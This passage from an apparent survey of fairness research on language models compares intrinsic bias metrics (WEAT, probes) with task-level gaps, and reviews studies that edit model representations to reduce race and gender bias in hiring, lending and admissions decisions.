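Researchers who measure stereotypes in language models distinguish intrinsic metrics, computed on representations or word associations without a task, from extrinsic metrics, computed on the outputs of a system doing a task. Probe leakage is an intrinsic metric and the TPR gap is an extrinsic one. But most of this research uses word-association metrics, such as how closely a model associates "woman" with "nurse", rather than probe leakage. Its findings about why intrinsic and extrinsic metrics disagree apply to leakage only where leakage disagrees with task bias for the same reasons.

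### Associations between words

The best-known of these metrics is the word-embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test of people's implicit associations. It applies to a word embedding, a table that gives each word one fixed vector. The user chooses two sets of target words, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words and female words. Each target word w then gets a score:

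s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to the male words − average cosine similarity of w to the female words

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The final result is an effect size:

effect size = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / standard deviation of s over all target words

Suppose "salary" and "office" score 0.10 and 0.06, while "home" and "wedding" score −0.04 and −0.08. The two pairs average 0.08 and −0.06, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.073, so the effect size is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If a debiasing method shrank all four scores to a tenth of their size, the effect size would still be 1.9. Tokpo and colleagues found a milder case with SEAT, a version of WEAT for models that read words in context. One debiasing method lowered the unnormalised score of the language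 model ALBERT by 88%, but the effect size by only 32%.

WEAT compares the meanings of words, while a gender probe predicts a particular person's gender. An encoder could place "nurse" and "surgeon" equally close to "she" and "he" but record each biography's pronoun in a separate coordinate. A probe could then identify everyone's gender even though the occupations had no gender association. Conversely, an encoder could give all nurses one vector close to "she" and all surgeons one vector close to "he". If each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, a probe could predict gender from these vectors no better than chance, despite the strong association. Applying LEACE to finished biography vectors would not change the word embedding's WEAT score, because it edits only the encoder's output.

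### Embeddings with more and less bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias on a task. They knew of no earlier study that had done so. They trained hundreds of models using the embedding algorithms word2vec and fastText. The tasks were coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. The Spanish experiments covered bias against migrants as well as gender bias.

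They needed embeddings with different amounts of bias, so they made some less stereotyped than usual and others more so. One method was to remove up to 5% of the training text. Removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the bias, and removing sentences such as "She was a talented analyst" increases it. The other method edits a finished embedding, for example by moving "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper". They then froze each embedding, trained a task model on it, and compared its WEAT score with the model's gaps in precision and recall. (Recall is another name for the true positive rate.)

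The comparison covered 32 combinations of task, type of bias, embedding algorithm, WEAT word list and gap. If WEAT were reliable, it would correlate positively with the gap in all of them. The clearest relationship was in coreference with word2vec, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps. Coreference with fastText showed no correlation. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap across edited embeddings but negatively across embeddings trained on edited text, and the two trends cancelled when pooled. The Spanish results included some negative correlations and a single positive one, which the researchers thought was probably noise.

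Even the direction of task bias depended on the embedding. Before any debiasing, the English hate speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women if it used fastText, but 4 points lower if it used word2vec.

### Metrics for different stereotypes

One possible reason for the weak correlations is that the two metrics often concerned different stereotypes. One WEAT list compares maths words with arts words, while WinoBias, the coreference test, covers occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with words from the task data. For coreference, they used the WinoBias occupations with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they selected words that were unusually common in hateful tweets or in tweets linked to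 one group, and they added a comparison by race. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1 across 45 embeddings.

| Task bias | Standard WEAT words | Words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

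Matching WEAT's words to the task's makes a very large difference for coreference, but partly because Katô and Miyao also used the task's words to edit the embeddings. In the comparison with standard words, their edits had mainly moved words related to the standard lists, such as "algebra" and "poetry", which matter little for WinoBias. The high correlations therefore show that WEAT and task bias change together when an edit targets the words the task depends on. This is more like varying the strength of one erasure method than comparing different methods. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had an F1 difference of about 0.1 on WinoBias.

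They also tested a metric closer to a probe, which trains a classifier to separate the two sets of attribute words and then applies it to the target words. With matched words, this metric's correlation with coreference bias was only 0.56 to 0.67, and embeddings with similar scores had very different task bias.

Katô and Miyao hypothesize that WEAT works for WinoBias because the coreference model links a pronoun to one of two occupations, which is close to what WEAT measures. In hate speech detection, a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful, so word associations may be less informative about the classifier's decisions. This hypothesis would need tests on more tasks.

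Matching what the two kinds of metric measure also improved their agreement in full language models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared two association metrics with four task-level metrics in 19 models, for gender, race and religion. Of the 24 correlations, eleven were positive and thirteen negative. They then replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one association metric with toxic and non-toxic ones. Eight of its nine correlations with toxicity metrics rose and the other stayed the same. The largest increase, for gender bias in generated text, was from 0.21 to 0.91. Many of the new correlations were still not statistically significant. When they compared stereotypes about the same racial groups in both metrics, the correlations rose only from −0.18 to 0.08 and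 from −0.08 to 0.19.

A stereotype about a group can also have little to do with how well a system works for that group. In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) imagine people from the north, south, east and west. Each group uses the word for one other group, and only to express something negative. Southerners, for example, complain about "northern" things. A sentiment classifier trained on these texts learns that "northern" is negative. Removing this association doesn't help northerners, because they never use the word. But if each text is a single word and the classifier now treats "northern" as neutral, its accuracy for southerners falls from 100% to 75%.

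Removing the association would help northerners only if they used the word more often than other people, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite evidence against it. In one study of Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a user was a young woman.

They also point out that WinoBias measures errors on sentences about women and men, not errors for female and male users. This matters less for the biographies, since people usually write their own. The gender probe and the TPR gap also concern the same attribute of the same people, so they are better matched than a list of maths words and a test about occupations. But the probe usually covers all occupations at once, so a separate probe for each occupation would be the closest equivalent of Katô and Miyao's matched words.

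### Metrics computed on different texts

Two metrics can also disagree because researchers compute them on different texts. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) used the occupation classifiers from the earlier study of retrained heads. In that study, compression measured on the biographies explained 57% of the variation in the sufficiency gap (r² = 0.567). When Orgad and Belinkov measured compression on WinoBias sentences, it explained only 2.5% (r² = 0.025). The relationship also disappeared for every other fairness metric they tested.

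Both comparisons used the same classifiers with the same task bias, so the change must come from the new compression scores. But if Orgad and Belinkov reused the earlier study's WinoBias probe, which predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation word, they changed the attribute as well as the text.

Task-level metrics also depend on the test data. Orgad and Belinkov trained a model on the original biographies and tested it on three versions of the test set, one unbalanced and two with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between the TPR gap and an occupation's share of women barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. For the precision gap, the correlation went from 0.71 to −0.80 when they balanced the test set by repeating biographies, and to −0.89 when they balanced it by discarding them.

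The earlier invented example of 900 female and 100 male nurses shows how this can happen. The classifier correctly recognises 810 of the women and 70 of the men. If it also wrongly labels 100 other women and 20 other men as nurses, its precision (the share of its nurse labels that are correct) is 89% for women and 78% for men. Balancing the test set by discarding 800 female nurses leaves 100, of whom the classifier recognises 90. The 100 wrongly labelled women remain, so precision for women falls to 47%. The classifier now appears to favour men, although its behaviour has not changed.

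A probe score after erasure has the same limitation. A company might fit and test its eraser on public biographies but use the classifier on CVs, where other words indicate gender and the eraser may work less well. The probe score is informative about the classifier's decisions only if the probe is tested on the same kind of text that the classifier is used on.

### Noisy and inconsistent metrics

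Random error in either metric weakens the correlation between them. If the errors are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first metric × reliability of the second)

A metric's reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements made with it. If two metrics each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 between them shows up as 0.4.

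Association metrics for language models are often unreliable. These models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so researchers insert it into supposedly neutral templates such as "This is the ___". In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) scored random sets of occupations for bias with several such templates. Neutral templates should rank the sets similarly, but many correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words. The results were more consistent when the researchers used the inserted word's vector instead of the whole sentence's.

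Cao and colleagues found a similar problem in a task-level metric that rates the sentiment of generated sentences. Sampling temperature controls how varied a model's output is. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0, with the same model and prompts, increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Some disagreements between metrics are systematic. Tokpo and colleagues applied three debiasing methods to BERT before fine-tuning it on biographies from fourteen occupations:

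- Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of stereotyped words, such as "nurse", are at right angles to those of gendered words, such as "she".
- Sent-debias finds the directions that vary most with gender and removes them from the finished vectors.
- Counterfactual pretraining uses extra text in which male and female terms are swapped.

They measured the result with SEAT and with the log probability bias score (LPBS), which compares how likely a model is to fill a blank with male versus female words. They also trained a probe on the vectors of gendered words and tested whether it assigned stereotyped words to the stereotypical gender.

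| Model | SEAT effect size | LPBS | Probe accuracy on stereotyped words | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.135 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.140 |
| Sent-debias | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.132 |
| Counterfactual pretraining | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.132 |

Context-debias looks very successful by SEAT but harmful by LPBS, while Sent-debias shows no effect by SEAT but a large effect by LPBS. Context-debias's good SEAT score is unsurprising because the method directly changes the angles between word vectors, which SEAT measures. The TPR gaps differ by less than their margins of error (0.02 to 0.03), so none of the three internal measures could have predicted an improvement in the gap.

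The probe results for Sent-debias show that accuracy and confidence can give opposite impressions. After debiasing, the probe was nearly as accurate as before, but the average distance of its predicted probabilities from 50% fell from 20 percentage points to 2.

Leakage scores on the biographies do not depend on templates, and the dataset is large, so random error probably affects them less than it affects SEAT. Random error also cannot explain the clearest exception in the comparison by Shen and colleagues, a method that left the attribute fully recoverable in every run but still had some of the smallest gaps.

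### Too few models

Several of these studies compared so few models that they could easily have missed a real relationship. The table shows how large a correlation must be, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Study | Models or embeddings | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delobelle and colleagues, biographies | 5 | 0.88 |
| Cao and colleagues, generated text | 12 | 0.58 |
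| Cabello and colleagues | 13 | 0.55 |
| Cao and colleagues, classification | 19 | 0.46 |
| Katô and Miyao | 45 | 0.29 |

Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models on *Bias in Bios* and compared the TPR difference with several internal metrics. They found mostly negative correlations, some of them strong, and say this is expected because a higher score on the biographies means more bias. This explanation is hard to follow, since a higher score on an association metric such as WEAT also means more bias, so agreement would produce a positive correlation. With five models, however, even a fairly strong negative correlation could be due to chance.

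Cabello and colleagues tested 13 models, comparing three measures of association bias with two measures of how well the models predict the words women and men choose to complete a sentence. They conclude that association bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but report only the sign of each correlation. When the correlations are calculated from their published scores, ignoring the direction of the bias, five of the six lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is significant, at about 0.61, meaning that models with stronger associations tended to have larger gaps between women and men. One significant result in six is weak evidence of a relationship, but the data are too limited to rule one out.

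Katô and Miyao also object that none of the 19 models in Cao and colleagues' study had been debiased. If models have similar levels of bias, other differences between them, such as size and training data, can hide a relationship between internal and task-level measures.

Small samples cannot account for all the disagreement. Katô and Miyao had enough embeddings to detect a moderate correlation, but the highest they found for hate speech with WEAT was 0.33, which would explain about 11% of the variation. Small samples do limit the evidence on leakage, since Shen and colleagues compared only eight methods, and Orgad and colleagues only four kinds of training data.

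### Bias learned during fine-tuning

A language model can also acquire task bias during fine-tuning, after researchers have measured its internal bias. Steed and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a version of RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned no stereotypes from pre-training. It was less accurate than the pre-trained model (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but it learned nearly the same pattern of bias from the biographies alone. The two models' true-positive-rate ratios in the 28 occupations correlated at 0.93.

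In the ordinary model, internal and task bias had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations. The internal metric measured how strongly the model associated each occupation with "she" rather than "he" before fine-tuning. But most of the correlation disappeared once Steed and colleagues controlled for each occupation's share of women in the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in that share went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A reduction in the model's association as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses went with only a 0.5% change in the ratio. Stereotypes in the general text and in the biographies probably have a common source, so the two metrics can correlate even if neither bias causes the other.

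The fine-tuning data explain only part of the disagreement. In these experiments, changing how often groups appeared in the data could reduce bias only in models without pre-training. Jin and colleagues found that some benefits of earlier debiasing survived fine-tuning on a new dataset. Steed and colleagues measured the effect of Sent-debias with LPBS, which Tokpo and colleagues argue is unsuitable for this method because Sent-debias leaves the model's inner layers unchanged. This objection does not affect the experiment with random weights, which does not depend on Sent-debias.

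Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues froze their embeddings, so later training could not have overwritten them. The correlations between internal and task-level bias measures were still inconsistent, so changes to the encoder cannot be the only reason the measures disagree. The network on top of the embeddings could still learn bias from the task data.

The same is true of a head retrained after post-hoc erasure. But if a developer debiases a model and then fine-tunes the whole encoder, a probe score measured before fine-tuning may no longer apply.

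Tokpo and colleagues applied Sent-debias to the occupation head's input vector, so one of their results is especially relevant to erasure. Swapping the gendered terms in a biography changed the predicted probabilities by 0.051 on average with the original model and by only 0.007 with Sent-debias, yet the TPR gap with Sent-debias was still 0.132. This is not an exact test of post-hoc erasure, since fine-tuning probably changed the encoder too. But it suggests that a classifier's predictions can barely depend on words such as "she" while its true positive rates still differ between women and men, because their biographies differ in other ways.

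## Attribute information and decisions in prompted language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a classifier on labelled examples. A company that screens CVs with a large language model can skip this step. It puts the CV into a prompt, asks whether to interview the candidate and reads the answer. This is closest to the case of an operator with a frozen head, except that the whole network is frozen.

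### How a prompt becomes a decision

A language model splits the prompt into tokens and computes a vector for each token at every layer. Through a mechanism called attention, a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens, so the last token's vector comes to summarise the whole prompt. The output layer uses this vector to score every possible next token. If the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", the decision depends on

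margin = (w_yes − w_no) · h

where h is the last token's final vector, and w_yes and w_no are the output layer's fixed weights for the two answers. The model favours "Yes" when the margin is positive.

As with the frozen occupation head, if two groups' average h differs by d, their average margins differ by (w_yes − w_no) · d. The margin difference can be zero even when a probe easily recovers race, because race may shift h only in coordinates where the two answers have the same weights.

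Middle layers are harder to analyse because many nonlinear steps follow them. If a researcher erases race from the last token's vector at layer 10, layer 11 can pick it up again from the vector for the applicant's name in the prompt. A probe score also applies to only one layer and one token, so a model has no single amount of leakage.

### Present, used and usable information

Information is present at some point in a model if a probe can recover it there. It is used if removing or replacing it changes the decision. It is usable if the rest of the model could act on it, for instance under a different prompt, whether or not it does so now. (For Xu and colleagues, "usable" referred to what a probe can extract.)

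A probe tests only whether information about a property is present in a model's representations. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which tests whether the model uses that information by erasing the property and checking whether the model's predictions change. Adding information, or searching for a prompt that brings out its effect, tests whether the model can use it.

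Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that Mistral-7B contained information about how groups differ in opinion but barely used it. The model had to predict how groups such as Asian Hindus answer opinion surveys. In one small part of the network, the distances between groups correlated with real differences in opinion, at up to 0.63. But replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

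A probe's weights do not show which information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe for truthfulness and found that the internal features most closely aligned with the probe's weights do not necessarily drive the model's answers.

### Occupations that lean the same way inside and out

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, provide some of the strongest evidence that internal gender information and output bias go together. Unlike many of the older correlation studies, they used identical prompts for both measurements. Each prompt names an occupation but no gender, as in "My friend is a nurse". They had Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and gemma-7b continue the text 60 times per occupation, and a larger model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral:

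output bias = (female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

For the internal measure, they derived a gender direction at each layer from word pairs such as "she" and "he", then calculated how far the prompt's last vector lay along it. In Llama, the internal ranking of fourteen occupations correlated strongly with the ranking by output bias, starting from the earliest layers. For control topics such as diseases, the correlation was weak and inconsistent.

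They tested whether models use the gender direction by removing it from every token's vector at every layer. Llama's polarisation score, which measures how much output bias varies between occupations, fell from 0.44 to 0.08. After this edit, they measured only the outputs, so it is unclear whether a new probe could still have found gender information along other directions.

Fine-tuning affected the outputs much more than the representations. Training Llama on more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias changed its output bias for "electrician" from −0.90 to −0.17. The representations of occupations moved only somewhat closer together along the gender direction and remained more spread out there than along random directions. After fine-tuning, the model's internal ranking of occupations still matched the original model's output bias about as well as before.

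The fine-tuned model could still use the gender information that remained. When Bouchouchi and colleagues asked it to describe people in line with the gender roles of the 1950s, polarisation rose to 0.39, and removing the gender direction lowered it to 0.11. Some of this polarisation is only the model following the instruction to use stereotypes. But fine-tuning also failed to reduce bias in bedtime stories, where the model was not told to use them.

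These results concern which occupations lean towards women or men within a single model. A rank correlation does not measure the size of a bias, so it could not have shown how much fine-tuning helped. Like WEAT, the internal measure captures an occupation's association with gender, not the gender of an actual person.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, report even stronger correlations, but both of their measures come from a model's outputs. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. Their "intrinsic" measure uses the next-word probabilities the model gives to the two occupations the pronoun could refer to. They also gave the model the same choice as a multiple-choice question. With each method, they calculated how much more often the model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Across forty occupations,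 the two sets of differences correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

This is a much closer match than researchers usually found after fine-tuning, probably in part because the weights and sentences stayed the same. The size of the bias could still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with the multiple-choice prompt. On a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality. Sivakumar and colleagues did not probe or edit the models' representations and make no causal claim.

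### First names and occupations

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, also used the biographies, but with prompted models. They took 270 biographies from each of the twenty-eight occupations, with names and gendered pronouns removed, and inserted each of 470 first names in turn. Every name therefore appeared in the same biographies, and each model answered more than 3.5 million prompts.

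Their bias coefficient is the correlation between how feminine a name is, according to US records, and the true positive rate (TPR) for biographies with that name. Their internal coefficient is the rank correlation between the name's position along a gender direction and the probability the model gives to the correct occupation. The table shows five occupations for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Occupation | Share of women | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
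|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 92.8% | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 90.9% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Professor | 45.1% | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Surgeon | 14.8% | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pastor | 24.1% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

Across all twenty-eight occupations, the two coefficients correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. However, the internal coefficient barely reflected the bias for nurses, indicated a bias for professors where there was none, and had the wrong sign for surgeons. Some of the correlation also results from how the internal coefficient is defined, because it includes the model's probability for the correct occupation, which largely determines the TPR.

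An and colleagues measured leakage in Llama using sentences from Wikipedia. A classifier given only a name's position along the gender direction predicted the name's usual gender with 75% accuracy, about as well as one given the full vector. Because the test used Wikipedia sentences, it produced one score for the whole model, which could not have distinguished these occupations, whose bias coefficients range from −0.55 to 0.68. An and colleagues did not edit the representations.

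### Reducing stereotypes before training a classifier

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, reduced stereotypes in three models and then measured the models' decisions. They fine-tuned the models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", then used them to predict income, employment and credit risk from table rows written out as text.

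The researchers trained these classifiers rather than relying on prompting alone. In one version, they trained a logistic regression on the frozen model's vectors. In the other, shown in the table, they fine-tuned the language model for each task. The decision columns give the gap in equalised odds, which is separation for yes-or-no decisions.

| Model | Gap in answer probabilities | Decisions: income | Decisions: employment | Decisions: credit |
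|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

The gap in answer probabilities fell by 85% to 93%, but the gaps in income and employment decisions fell by only 4% to 11%. Results for credit varied more, perhaps because that dataset is small. Eight of the nine decision gaps shrank (p = 0.019 in the paper's sign test), but the nine results come from only three models and three datasets, so they are not independent.

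Phi-3 Mini had the smallest absolute reduction in the probability gap but the largest reduction in every decision gap. Arzaghi and colleagues therefore say that their experiments do not establish a direct or monotonic relationship between the two reductions. They also did not measure leakage after the edit. A probe could probably still recover the person's sex, because the written-out rows can state it and the method balances answers without hiding it.

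### Equal mortgage approvals with race still encoded

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B to approve or deny 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name, so race had almost no net effect.

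The distance between the groups' average last-token vectors grew from near zero to about 1,200 by the second-to-last of 48 layers, then dropped to about 8 after the last. The researchers interpret this growth as amplification of race information. But the distance was about 1% of the size of the vectors at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the growth may come from the vectors getting larger. Because the means differ, some linear probe for race must do better than a constant guess, but the researchers did not train one, so its accuracy is unknown.

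To test whether the model could use this information, they took 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved and added multiples of the average difference to their vectors. Pushing the vectors towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. This took about forty times the natural difference, so it doesn't show how the model decides on ordinary applications. The same kind of push had little effect in the last layers.

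Adding the layer-46 difference at layer 24 worked even better, reversing all 32 approvals at ten times its natural size. The researchers conclude that the later layers still carry information relevant to the decision. The layer-46 difference is also much longer, which may explain some of its greater effect. Length cannot explain all of it, because pushing applications with Black-associated names the same distance in the opposite direction had little effect. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where approvals for Black-associated names were the easiest to overturn.

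Prompts offer more practical evidence that the information is usable. Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without mentioning race. The most effective prompt told the model to consider "social credibility", including the applicant's name. With this prompt, the model approved 37.6% of applications with White-associated names and 10.0% of the others. Two of the four prompts from the search did not mention names and produced smaller gaps, of about 8 and 2 percentage points.

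A company could therefore have equal approval rates across groups with one prompt and a large gap with another, even though the model's weights are the same. The study added information but never erased any, so it does not show whether erasure would have prevented the gap.

### Editing one layer or all of them

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested removing race information in a frozen model. Nguyen and Tan asked Gemma 2B to decide on invented university and job applications in which only the name suggested race. To compute their BiasScore, they gave each profile an Asian, Black, Latino and White name in turn, took the standard deviation of the resulting decisions, averaged it over profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 at most.

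They first searched for a set of directions that carried race's effect on the decision. They replaced the part of one applicant's vector that lay along these directions with the same part of another applicant's vector, and adjusted the directions to match the effect of changing the name. At the best layer for admissions, the swap gave the same decision as changing the name 85% of the time. Because the directions were chosen for their effect on the decision, they may not capture race information that does not affect it.

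The researchers then edited the last token's vector at that one layer, either replacing its values along these 500 directions with their average over all races or removing the directions.

| Task and edit | BiasScore | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 49.75% | 62.00% |
| Admissions, averaged | 5.75 | 62.75% | 57.50% |
| Admissions, removed | 2.60 | 63.75% | 62.25% |
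| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 62.00% | 69.50% |
| Hiring, averaged | 5.31 | 67.50% | 66.00% |
| Hiring, removed | 0.00 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The perfect hiring score is an extreme case of levelling down, because the model rejected everyone. Removing 500 random directions had the same effect in both tasks. Averaging worked better in hiring, but in admissions it reversed the gap between Black and White applicants.

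The directions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but they failed when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profile as a bulleted list. In that format, averaging lowered the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points, to between about 1% and 5% for each race. They report decisions after each edit, but no probe score.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) got more consistent results by editing every token at every layer. They gave real CVs names that suggested different races and genders and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding details about a real company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and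 female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when they had changed the decision.

They derived the race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial decision prompts. For each attribute, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is a token's vector, u is the unit vector in the attribute's direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. After the edit, every vector has the same position along u.

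In the four open models the researchers edited, the gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not just make the models reject everyone. As in the SPLICE experiments on frozen Llama models, the goal was to reduce bias without doing much other damage.

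Karvonen and Marks report decisions and general ability after the edit, but they do not report leakage. Their formula does not generally produce linear guardedness. To get u, the direction the edit removes, they divide each coordinate of the difference between the group means by that coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose the means differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3. Then the unit vector u is about (0.95, 0.32), and after the edit the means still differ by (−0.2, 0.6). Some linear probe could therefore still do better than guessing, even on the data used to find the direction. If the group means also still differ in their models, decisions became nearly equal while some race and gender information remained.

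*MANCE* reports the kind of measurement missing here. It applies erasers to the middle layer of language models from thirteen families, then measures leakage and how well a control concept survives (profession, when the erased concept is gender). Testing both leakage and decisions on the same edited model would show how much leakage can remain when decisions are equal.

### Why paired applications are an easy case

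The hiring, admissions and mortgage studies compare applications that are identical except for signals of race or gender. Both groups therefore have the same qualifications and base rate, so equal acceptance rates do not require a gap in true positive rates, unlike in the 80/20 population. Karvonen and Marks's artificial prompts also vary race and gender within fixed scenarios, so the directions they found should contain little information about qualifications. Directions found from real applicants could contain more, as in the earlier example of CV screening.

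Results from more complicated tasks are less encouraging. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. One feature responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening race information raised the model's estimate of the risk that a patient would become belligerent, so the model was at least able to use that information. Switching off race-related features reduced bias in simple health tasks but did not reliably reduce it when the model predicted risks from clinical notes.

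An edit can also reduce bias for some occupations or attributes and increase it for others. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that switching off features linked to race and names greatly reduced racial bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones. Editing education-related features reduced gender bias but increased racial bias.
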